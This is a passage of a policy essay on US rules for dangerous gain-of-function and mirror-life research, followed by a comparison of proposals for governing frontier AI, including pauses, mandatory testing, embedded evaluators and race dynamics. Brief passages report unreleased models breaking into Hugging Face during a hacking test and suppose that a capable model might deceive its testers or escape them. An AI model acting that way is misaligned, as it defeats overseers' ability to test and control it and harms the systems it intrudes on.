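In May 2024 the White House published a policy to replace P3CO, due to take effect a year later. It combined P3CO with the older rules on research that people might misuse, and placed work on enhanced pathogens in a group called Category 2.

The new definition addressed much of NSABB's criticism. According to *Category 2* (2025), a University of Central Florida guide, a pathogen no longer had to be "highly" transmissible or virulent, and moderate disease could be enough. An experiment could count if it helped a pathogen evade people's existing immunity, whatever organism the researcher started with. Texas Tech University told its scientists that recreating an extinct pandemic pathogen would also count, even without enhancing it.

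Officials changed the referral process less. As Virginia Tech explained to its researchers, scientists now had to say in their proposals if they thought their work might belong in Category 2, while the funding agency still decided whether it did. An agency would have found it harder to overlook a project the applicant had flagged, but if both considered the work harmless, nobody else would necessarily look at it.

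There was almost no time to test this policy before President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May 2025. The order suspended federally funded research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research and called for another new policy. NIH issued instructions that month and again in June.

Officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The 2014 pause was narrower, covering only three kinds of virus.

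### The July 2026 policy

The replacement came out on 20 July 2026. U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for DGOF research altogether. It also bars money for research in foreign countries of concern. The DGOF definition has two parts, and a project must meet both to fall under the ban. First, the research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

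1. making a biological agent's harmful effects worse;
2. disrupting a beneficial immune response to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
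7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle or serious trade losses for farmers.

The list in the 2026 policy is nearly identical to one HHS included in P3CO to tell reviewers which projects needed extra care. P3CO applied only to pathogens that might cause a human pandemic, and its list helped reviewers examine a handful of projects. The 2026 policy applies to any microorganism or toxin that can harm a person, an animal, a plant, the food supply or natural resources, and its list helps determine what the government will not fund across most of microbiology.

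The policy calls a project "potential DGOF" research if it could lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. The government may still fund such a project after a review. Whether a project is reviewed or banned depends partly on probability. The policy does not cover outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. A "non-trivial" likelihood requires a review, and a "substantial risk" leads to a ban. The policy gives no numbers for either term, so two careful reviewers could easily set the thresholds differently.

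A scientist studying how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug would probably not have needed a P3CO review, because tuberculosis is unlikely to spread uncontrollably. But drug resistance is on the 2026 list, so she now has to work out how likely her experiment is to produce a resistant strain and whether that strain could do serious harm outside the laboratory. If the purpose of the experiment is to produce one, only the possible harm matters. According to a footnote, any contribution to new treatments "should be weighed against" that harm. The definition therefore includes a comparison of risks and benefits, even though it covers research that, under the policy's opening paragraph, nobody should do "in any circumstance".

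Before applying for money, the scientist must judge whether her project is DGOF or potential DGOF research and state her answer in writing. If she thinks it may be either, she and a committee at her university prepare an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they must add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. A university official certifies that the application is truthful, and the agency checks for anything the applicant missed.

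A single independent body then reviews potential DGOF projects for all the agencies. It is supposed to finish within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 if an agency requests a faster review for an emergency or a national security need. It checks that a project does not amount to DGOF research. The P3CO group could approve enhanced-pathogen work if the benefits looked large, but this body cannot approve DGOF research on those grounds. The policy also does not provide for exemptions like those the NIH director gave during the 2014 pause. The body makes a recommendation, and the agency still decides whether to award the money.

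Several of these rules respond to GAO's complaints. The review body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report on its recommendations every year. Most important, each year it may randomly audit up to 25 percent of the projects that scientists said were not covered. P3CO had no comparable check on projects that nobody referred. Random audits at that rate would still miss at least three out of four wrong answers, but they would give scientists and agencies some reason not to bend the definition to avoid review.

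A scientist or university that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. Grant recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, so false answers could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act. If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. Scientists can be punished for failing to recognize DGOF research as well as for hiding it.

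### What had changed by December 2026

Very little of this was visibly working by early December. The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body, and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities. At the beginning of December, the HHS page for reviews under the new policy listed none. HHS said there that a federally funded research centre would run the review body, with details to follow. No agency appears to have published its guidance, although the policy elsewhere gives department heads 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

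The delay affects research that officials have already stopped. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told scientists in July that projects flagged in 2025 would remain paused until agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed. Those projects seem to have been paused for about nineteen months. Much the same happened in 2014, when officials quickly decided to pause research but were very slow to decide what should come next.

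NIH is also replacing its Guidelines on recombinant DNA, which grew out of Asilomar. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a policy that would cover all biological hazards, relax requirements for low-risk work and strengthen the university biosafety committees. NIH held six regional listening sessions before writing the draft and took comments on it until 19 October.

### The arguments over the ban

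The government says the possible benefits of some experiments clearly do not justify the risks, so it should not pay for them anywhere. P3CO's history partly supports this argument. Reviewers were supposed to compare risks with benefits, but Gryphon's assessment had given them no absolute measure of the risk. If nobody can make that comparison properly, a review may depend on how much the reviewers like the project. A ban on a whole category avoids this problem and is harder for a funding agency to argue its way around. The government also says the policy still allows scientists to develop essential medical products and defenses against biological weapons.

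ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the categories are too broad, and said that shutting down the research they describe would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". The tuberculosis suspensions are good evidence for this complaint, although ASM's opposition is unsurprising given that many of its members depend on grants of this kind. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards, but that the government should invest in safer facilities and better training. Those investments would help with accidents, most of which begin with human error, but would do less about deliberate misuse or about experiments that are not worth doing even in an excellent laboratory.

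Marc Lipsitch's doubts are more damaging to the policy because he has campaigned for stricter rules since before the 2014 pause. He told the reporters that nobody could be sure how it would work, and that it might be too loose or too strict. The text allows for both, because a sympathetic reviewer could use the footnote about treatments to excuse almost any study of a dangerous virus, while a nervous university lawyer could read the list of outcomes and advise against studying drug resistance at all. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also mentions supporters of tighter regulation who fear that the wording will complicate the rules.

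Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The text does not support such a strong claim about motive, since it sets up a procedure for approving borderline projects. But the policy is likely to discourage research even if nobody intended it to. A scientist who wrongly says her work is covered loses some time, but if she wrongly says it is not, she may lose five years of funding, so she has good reason to choose a different experiment.

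Better guidance could resolve some of these objections, for example by setting how likely an outcome must be to count as a "substantial risk". The delay in publishing that guidance is therefore more serious than an ordinary bureaucratic lapse.

### Whether virologists brought this on themselves

*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, an essay published in The New Atlantis shortly before the 2025 order, argues that virologists lost by treating a public question as a technical one. For more than a decade they debated probabilities and definitions with their critics in journals and at official workshops. But experts cannot calculate how much risk a society should accept in return for knowledge. Most people had never heard of this research before Covid-19, and virologists had never seriously tried to explain to them why it was worth doing.

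The essay is right about what kind of question it was. Unlike patients in a drug trial, the people who might catch an escaped virus have not agreed to take the risk. Better calculations would not have solved that lack of consent, and the two sides did not trust each other's calculations anyway. At a National Academies workshop during the pause, Ron Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's estimates by saying he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense".

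It is less convincing as an explanation of why virologists lost when they did. Their critics also argued in technical terms, and Lipsitch was one of the main people producing the estimates. Experts had been gradually tightening the rules since 2012, and the 2024 policy would have tightened them again. Covid-19 and the 2024 election turned that gradual change into a ban. The pandemic made people angry about virology and showed how badly prepared they were for a new virus. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, two prominent defenders of the research, conceded in August 2020 that their opponents had been right about this lack of preparation. A better public case beforehand might have softened the reaction but probably would not have prevented it.

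The essay also suggests that virologists might have won a more lasting policy if they had involved the public. The Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 is some evidence for this, but its decision lasted partly because recombinant DNA turned out to be safe. Enhanced viruses would have been a harder test, and well-informed citizens might reasonably have voted to stop the work.

The 2025 order also did not put the question to the public in the way the essay recommends. An elected president took the decision away from the experts, which gave it more democratic authority than an NSABB vote would have had. But a later president can reverse his executive order with another one. The policy also calls for a review at least every four years.

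### Mirror life

Scientists and the government came much closer to agreement about mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses one form of each main type. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Huxiu describes the fear that such an organism might, in theory, threaten all life on Earth. In December 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror bacteria, warned against making them.

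The July 2026 policy turned this warning into a funding condition. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" under the first of the seven outcomes. The fit is slightly awkward, since building a mirror bacterium creates a new organism rather than enhancing an existing one, but the intention is clear. According to Huxiu, no government had yet passed a law against such research, and scientists were still divided over a ban.

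This case shows how the two models can work together. People who understood the research warned of its dangers, as Berg and his colleagues had, and the government then added a penalty that scientists could not impose on one another. The federal rule came about nineteen months after the public warning, while the dispute over enhanced bird flu had been going on since 2011.

But mirror life was a much easier case. The scientists spoke up before anyone could make a mirror organism, so they were giving up a distant goal. The bird-flu researchers had already finished their most worrying experiments when they agreed to stop, and they wanted to do more. Virologists also argued that their experiments would help protect people from viruses already circulating, whereas a mirror bacterium offered no comparable near-term benefit.

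The harder decisions about mirror life may come earlier in the research. The footnote mentions only the creation of whole organisms, and scientists have reasons besides building organisms to make mirror-image molecules. Someone, presumably the new review body once it exists, will have to decide how much of a mirror cell a laboratory may assemble with federal money before the work becomes potential DGOF research.

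## Who should decide on frontier AI: four positions

By the autumn of 2026, people were proposing nearly every arrangement for AI that biologists and officials had tried in biology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wanted the companies to restrain themselves, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a law with prison sentences. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the government to help develop ways of slowing the whole industry. Some scholars doubted that the biological precedents fitted AI very well.

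These people also disagree about what to stop. A developer trains a model, tests it, often uses it internally, and then releases it to customers. If a government blocks only the release, the developer still has the model, which a ban on training would have prevented. By the time NSABB debated in 2012 whether the bird-flu papers should be published, researchers had already made the viruses. Blocking a release resembles withholding those papers, except that a company can still use an unreleased model. The 2014 funding pause was closer to a ban on training.

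### Leave it to the developers

The oldest of these positions takes both its name and its method from Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. It then published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants. Under two of them, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and should keep strict control of any system designed to improve itself. Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed the list.

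Unlike the 1975 statement, the 2017 principles did not say which experiments to postpone or what precautions each kind of work required. Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* made this complaint and argued that the industry needed to agree on which research was hazardous and how to limit the hazards. That would have been hard in 2017, when models were weak. Berg's colleagues were not very confident when they sorted DNA experiments by risk, and nobody could have sorted AI experiments even that confidently.

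In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter much closer to the Berg letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The halt was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. The developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter called on governments to impose a halt if the developers could not arrange one quickly. A footnote listed gain-of-function research among the technologies that society had already paused.

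Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) presented the letter as a repeat of the 1974 call. The two were similar, but Cohen and Boyer were asking colleagues to postpone experiments like their own, while few of the letter's best-known signers were training the kind of models they wanted to stop. No major developer stopped, and Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company within four months.

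Sacks made the case for self-restraint again in September 2026, though more as a challenge than as a plan. He had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had just called for slower development. Sacks replied that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, "is for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He added that if the companies did not slow down by themselves, he would conclude that they were playing election politics or seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the companies that helped write them (Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

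This is a fair challenge. Berg would have met it, because he put off his own experiment nearly three years before he asked anyone else to wait. It is also practical, because a handful of executives could act on it the same week, without waiting for Congress or for an agency to hire people who understood the models. Altman accepted part of it. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, though Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

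The two sides disagree about whether companies may legally slow down together. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they supply, and a joint slowdown might look like such an agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would therefore need government support. Sacks thinks the companies are exaggerating the problem, and accuses them of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He is right that one company needs no permission to train its next model more slowly, but the legal doubt is about a joint promise, which would let each company slow down without losing ground to the others.

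Sacks would rely on product liability and the market to discipline developers, and he opposes an approval process that would override liability. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability has a clear advantage over approval because no official has to predict which model will be dangerous. Developers choose what to build and pay for the damage it causes. European law will make liability claims easier from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will then have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

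Liability is much less suited to the harms that Amodei fears. No company could pay for a worldwide catastrophe, and a court can award damages only after one has happened. Product law may also barely apply to a model that its developer has never sold. The incident that alarmed Amodei most involved models that OpenAI had not released.

Some proposals for private governance try to keep the developers' expertise while adding an outside check. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested that the government authorize private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball's scheme resembles Asilomar in that developers could decline to join and specialists would write the standards. But it would rule out some of the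 lawsuits that Sacks relies on, so the two proposals are hard to combine.

People who favor restraint often use Asilomar to argue that caution need not hold back progress. The moratorium lasted seven months, most of the work resumed, and a biotechnology industry grew up within a few years. In an article that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, a participant called the self-imposed halt unprecedented, "but it worked". Berg, quoted in Quartz, thought the guidelines had "proved remarkably effective". The episode is good evidence that a short halt can do little harm to a field if everyone joins it, but poor evidence about a long halt, because NIH relaxed its rules when the experiments turned out to be safe. If tests of a frontier model had worrying results, the same method would require its developer to keep waiting.

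NPR took up the comparison in October 2026. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) described the slowdown as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) followed a day later. The remedy depends on which kind of collective action problem this is. Suppose two developers would both prefer a joint slowdown to a race. If each would most like to race while the other slows down, their promises will fail unless somebody can punish cheating. If each would rather go slowly as long as the other does, they mainly need a way to check on each other. Sacks's challenge makes much more sense in the second case. The chief executives' public statements cannot show which case this is, because an executive who planned to cheat would say the same things.

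### Let the government decide

In June 2026, three months before that exchange, Amodei had proposed letting the government refuse a model. He had earlier favored laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results, because he thought rules written before the dangers were clear might cost a great deal and miss the real risks. He changed his mind largely because he concluded from Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by his own company, Anthropic, that frontier models were already a serious threat to computer security. He expected biological risks to follow.

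Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that might speed up the other three. If it found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government had authorized and inspected. To prevent political favoritism, the government could use its power only against those four dangers.

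Amodei compares his proposal to the rules for aircraft, cars and drugs, which companies may sell only after meeting safety standards. P3CO is the nearest biological precedent. His proposal would correct P3CO's worst fault, which was that NIH chose which projects the reviewers saw. Every model above a computing threshold would go to the testers, regardless of its developer's opinion of it. The testers' findings could also lead to a refusal that the company had to obey, whereas P3CO's reviewers could only advise the agency that wanted to fund the work.

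The proposal is weaker on what happens before release. In July 2026 two unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for machine learning, during a test of their hacking abilities. A power to block release would have come too late. Incident reports, better security and early enough testing for loss of control would have helped somewhat. Aviation law is stricter than Amodei's summary of it, because a manufacturer needs the regulator's permission even to fly an experimental prototype. A regulator who followed the analogy fully would want a say in how companies use their models internally.

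*On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by the former New York City councilman Joe Borelli, compares AI companies with the officials who let virologists proceed without adequate safeguards. Borelli argues that only the federal government can set real limits. He wants to require companies to report incidents and to extend an existing executive order on cyber threats to systems that they use only internally, but he opposes anything as drastic as the funding ban of July 2026. He writes as though gain-of-function research caused the Covid-19 pandemic, which remains in dispute, but his recommendations do not depend on that claim.

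Sanders would go much further. When he first floated a ban early in September, he said that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" should not control humanity's future (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). Three weeks later, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Each of the bill's three main parts has a counterpart in the gain-of-function case.

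- It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, much as the July 2026 policy rules out a whole category of experiments.
- It would halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The White House did roughly this in 2014, when it stopped funding first and worked out a policy afterwards.
- It would then require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system, as P3CO required a review before NIH could fund a project.

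The bill differs from all three in its legal force. The government's pause and its later ban only withheld funding, while this bill would apply to companies that have never applied for a grant. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

Its supporters argue that a private company has no right to risk everyone else's lives. Sanders asked whether people really wanted a machine that might act "independently of human control" once it was smarter than they were. Some people building the technology agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence might go extremely well or extremely badly, and he objected to taking that kind of gamble. At Google DeepMind, the engineer Swante Scholz thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. If they are right, it makes little sense to test a model only once it is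 finished, because a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or escape from them.

The 2014 pause lasted far longer than scheduled, which is a warning about the bill's second part. A pause that ends when a new department has written its rules could last a very long time, especially if Congress was slow to create the department or disliked the rules. Supporters of a ban might not mind, but companies and their customers would.

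The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, and it cannot bind developers in China. Sanders replies that the American and Chinese governments could negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. Borelli, who thinks a ban would be a mistake, uses the same comparison. Both agree that an American rule would need a foreign counterpart, though they would want very different terms.

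### Insiders warn and government binds

A third group thinks neither the companies nor the government can make this decision alone. Insiders can see a danger before officials do, but they need the government to control their rivals, and the government may need them to explain what to look for. This division of labour draws on the recombinant DNA episode, from the first warnings in 1973 to the NIH Guidelines. The warning about mirror life took a similar path from 2024 to 2026.

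*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, was the first large example in AI. It collected 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies, and the number had reached 1,370 by the end of August, according to the Washington Examiner. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country was under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

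The signers of the July statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. People have compared such statements to the Berg letter, in which Berg's committee promised to stop certain experiments. The signers promised nothing about their own work, so their statement is closer to the request for a study that Singer and Söll sent the year before the Berg letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have noticed this, because he added that he would like the laboratories to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

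Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps. In the first, each company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. They would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

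Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He said this pacing did not mean halting training. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used the time to study how models go wrong. Berg's signers gave a similar reason for their moratorium.

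Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier. Hassabis was a little more guarded, saying the direction was correct but the details needed working through (Berkowitz). Those details included how much to slow down. The leaders' endorsements also don't show whether their companies would follow through.

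By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI could improve itself, and a controlled pace for the frontier. This went well beyond his June proposal. A limit on self-improvement would restrict what a company does with its models before they go on sale. But he still rejected halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI would be large, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

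The obvious objection is that the insiders would benefit from the rules they are requesting. A leading company loses less from a slowdown if its competitors must slow down too. Berkowitz suggested that endorsing caution might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The scientists at Asilomar had much the same motive, since they feared action by Congress. The warning still deserves attention, but the insiders' mixed motives are a good reason for somebody else to write the rules. Dworkin's complaint about scientists writing their own rules applies more strongly to executives whose companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

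The insiders' plan also needs a government willing to act. In 1974 Berg's committee asked NIH to act, and it agreed. In September 2026 President Trump preferred to let the companies police themselves. He called the White House accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu). The one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not describe them.

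Set side by side, the proposals would affect training and release quite differently.

| Proposal | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stops for at least six months for models more powerful than GPT-4 | No direct limit |
| Mandatory testing, June 2026 | Continues | Government may block or reverse it |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | Continues while governments develop ways to slow it | No direct limit |
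| Sacks's challenge, September 2026 | Each company decides | Each company decides, and pays for harm |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Continues more slowly, with evaluators inside the company | Waits until the company has made the model safe |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Never for superintelligence; other advanced systems wait for federal rules | Needs federal approval |

### Doubts about both precedents

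Some researchers think these comparisons leave out too much. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of RAND, a policy research organization, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He concluded that governance in all four cases depended on whether people could agree on norms, how governments and private companies worked together, and whether there was something physical to control.

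The last of these matters a good deal for AI. A laboratory needs special rooms to handle a virus safely, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy or steal in the time it takes to transfer the data. That makes it more like encryption software, which governments found hard to contain once people had the code. Training a frontier model, however, takes enormous numbers of specialized chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and an inspector can find those. The nuclear comparison therefore fits training better than it fits a finished model. If RAND's point is right, it is a reason to prefer controls on training, or at least on the computers that make it possible, to controls that begin at release.

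The scholars Blue and Hogan attack the use of Asilomar more directly. They argue that when AI researchers held their own Asilomar, they borrowed the original's faults along with its prestige. One obvious fault is that the 2017 meeting, like the original, was by invitation, so its 90 percent rule measured agreement only among the people invited. A principle could pass easily if no attendee objected to it, even if people outside would have wanted something stricter or quite different.

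This criticism is sound, but it applies less to the proposals of 2026. The July statement asked a government to act, and Sanders's bill would take the decision away from the industry entirely. A broader guest list also didn't produce a clearer result when biologists returned to Asilomar in 2025. The better lesson from Blue and Hogan is probably that an AI company gains some of Berg's prestige by mentioning Asilomar, whether or not it has given anything up.

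RAND's comparison is harder to dismiss, because the technologies differ no matter who attends a meeting. But a legislator who agrees that no precedent fits still doesn't know what to do about a model that a company plans to train next month. Even someone who rejects both biological precedents has to give the decision to somebody, and will probably choose some mixture of company restraint and government power.

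### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the disagreement is about two questions. One is who would comply. Sacks expects a few companies to keep a promise if they mean it, while Sanders expects them to obey only a law. Amodei thinks a law can bind American companies, but that they can safely slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. None of them can get a direct answer from Asilomar or the 2014 pause, because most of the people who complied in those cases worked for universities and depended on public money.

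The other dispute is whether anyone can define which work should stop and when it may resume. The 2023 letter used GPT-4 as its limit, the June proposal uses computing power, and Sanders's bill uses human ability. The September essay calls for enough time to make each model safe, but doesn't specify how much. The 1976 Guidelines specified what a biologist had to learn about a piece of bird DNA before she could relax her precautions. The AI field has not yet agreed on what a developer would have to find in a model before relaxing its precautions.

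## Who would comply: rival AI companies and privately funded work

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and the world may be hardly any safer if those rivals carry on as before. This pressure worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic endorsed their statement as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Whether a promise is enough to overcome that pressure, or a law is needed, depends partly on how dangerous the companies think a race would be. An example with invented numbers shows why.

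### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they develop AI at the same pace, each earns 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 80 and the other earns 20. Racing also risks a disaster that would hurt both. Say each company estimates its expected loss from such a disaster at 20 if one company races and 30 if both do. The second racer adds less danger than the first because much of the danger already exists.

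The middle column of the table shows what each company has left after subtracting that loss. In the right-hand column, the market is the same but the companies are more frightened, and they put the expected loss at 40 if one races and 50 if both do.

| What the companies do | Moderate fear | Greater fear |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 each | 50 each |
| One races | Racer 60, other 0 | Racer 40, other −20 |
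| Both race | 20 each | 0 each |

With moderate fear, the two companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off slowing down together but both will race. If its rival slows down, a company gets a payoff of 60 by racing and 50 by slowing. If its rival races, it gets 20 by racing and 0 by slowing. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so neither has reason to keep a promise to slow down unless somebody enforces it.

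When companies are more afraid, each would rather slow down if its rival does, because slowing down yields 50 and racing yields 40. Each will still race if it expects its rival to race, because ending up with nothing is better than losing 20. These companies need a reliable way to check on each other more than they need punishment.

A penalty can solve the first problem. If a law imposed a penalty of 25 for racing, a company that raced would get 35 if its rival slowed down and −5 if its rival raced, and slowing down would be better in both cases. With a penalty of 15, racing would leave it with 45 or 5, and the company would slow down if it trusted its rival to do so and race if it did not. A weak penalty with good inspection might therefore work about as well as a strong one.

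There are more than two real developers, some are ahead of others, and they don't know how large the danger is. But the example suggests that an agreement may have become easier since 2023, if executives are as alarmed as they now say they are. In both columns, a company does worst if it slows down while its rival races, which is why a promise to stop regardless of what others do is so hard to keep.

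### How AI differs from biology in 1974

The biologists who observed the 1974 moratorium worked for employers with no market to lose, and their rivals were waiting too. Berg later wrote that most of them worked in public institutions and so could meet and voice their opinions. He added that economic self-interest complicates many issues in science and technology. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* contrasts these biologists with AI scientists, most of whom work for private companies.

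Secrecy makes the difference larger. A biologist gained little from a secret experiment, but an AI company can use a secret model in its own research or sell access to it without explaining how it works. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the training, citing competition and safety. A rival would have had to trust OpenAI's own account of whether it had stopped a training run.

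Some of the conditions of 1974 still hold. There are few frontier developers, certainly fewer than the laboratories that could join pieces of DNA in 1974, and their chief executives know one another. Developers could also agree in advance when to review a halt, as the biologists did by planning a conference for early 1975. Like the biologists, they fear legislation. Lotz reported at the end of November 2026 that power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were building. But the biologists also expected their main funder to take a position on their experiments, and the AI companies have no such funder.

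### What the companies have done since 2023

No major developer stopped after the open letter of March 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported in November that the organizers of a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision. The example makes the decision easy to understand, because such commitments expose a company to the worst result in the table. The decision also means that the developer most associated with caution would not commit in advance to stopping alone.

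Amodei thinks competition can reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem like a good fit for Anthropic. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but that being ahead also speeds up the field. The mechanism probably works best for practices that rivals can copy fairly easily, such as publishing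 a risk assessment, rather than a long delay, which would require them to give up much more.

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

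The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimate as two to three days, assuming that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues its other research and development. That assumption presumably explains most of the gap between six weeks and three days, since researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

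A second commitment impressed the group more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice throughout the period when AI is speeding up its own development would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two results are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that a waiting period causes little delay because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

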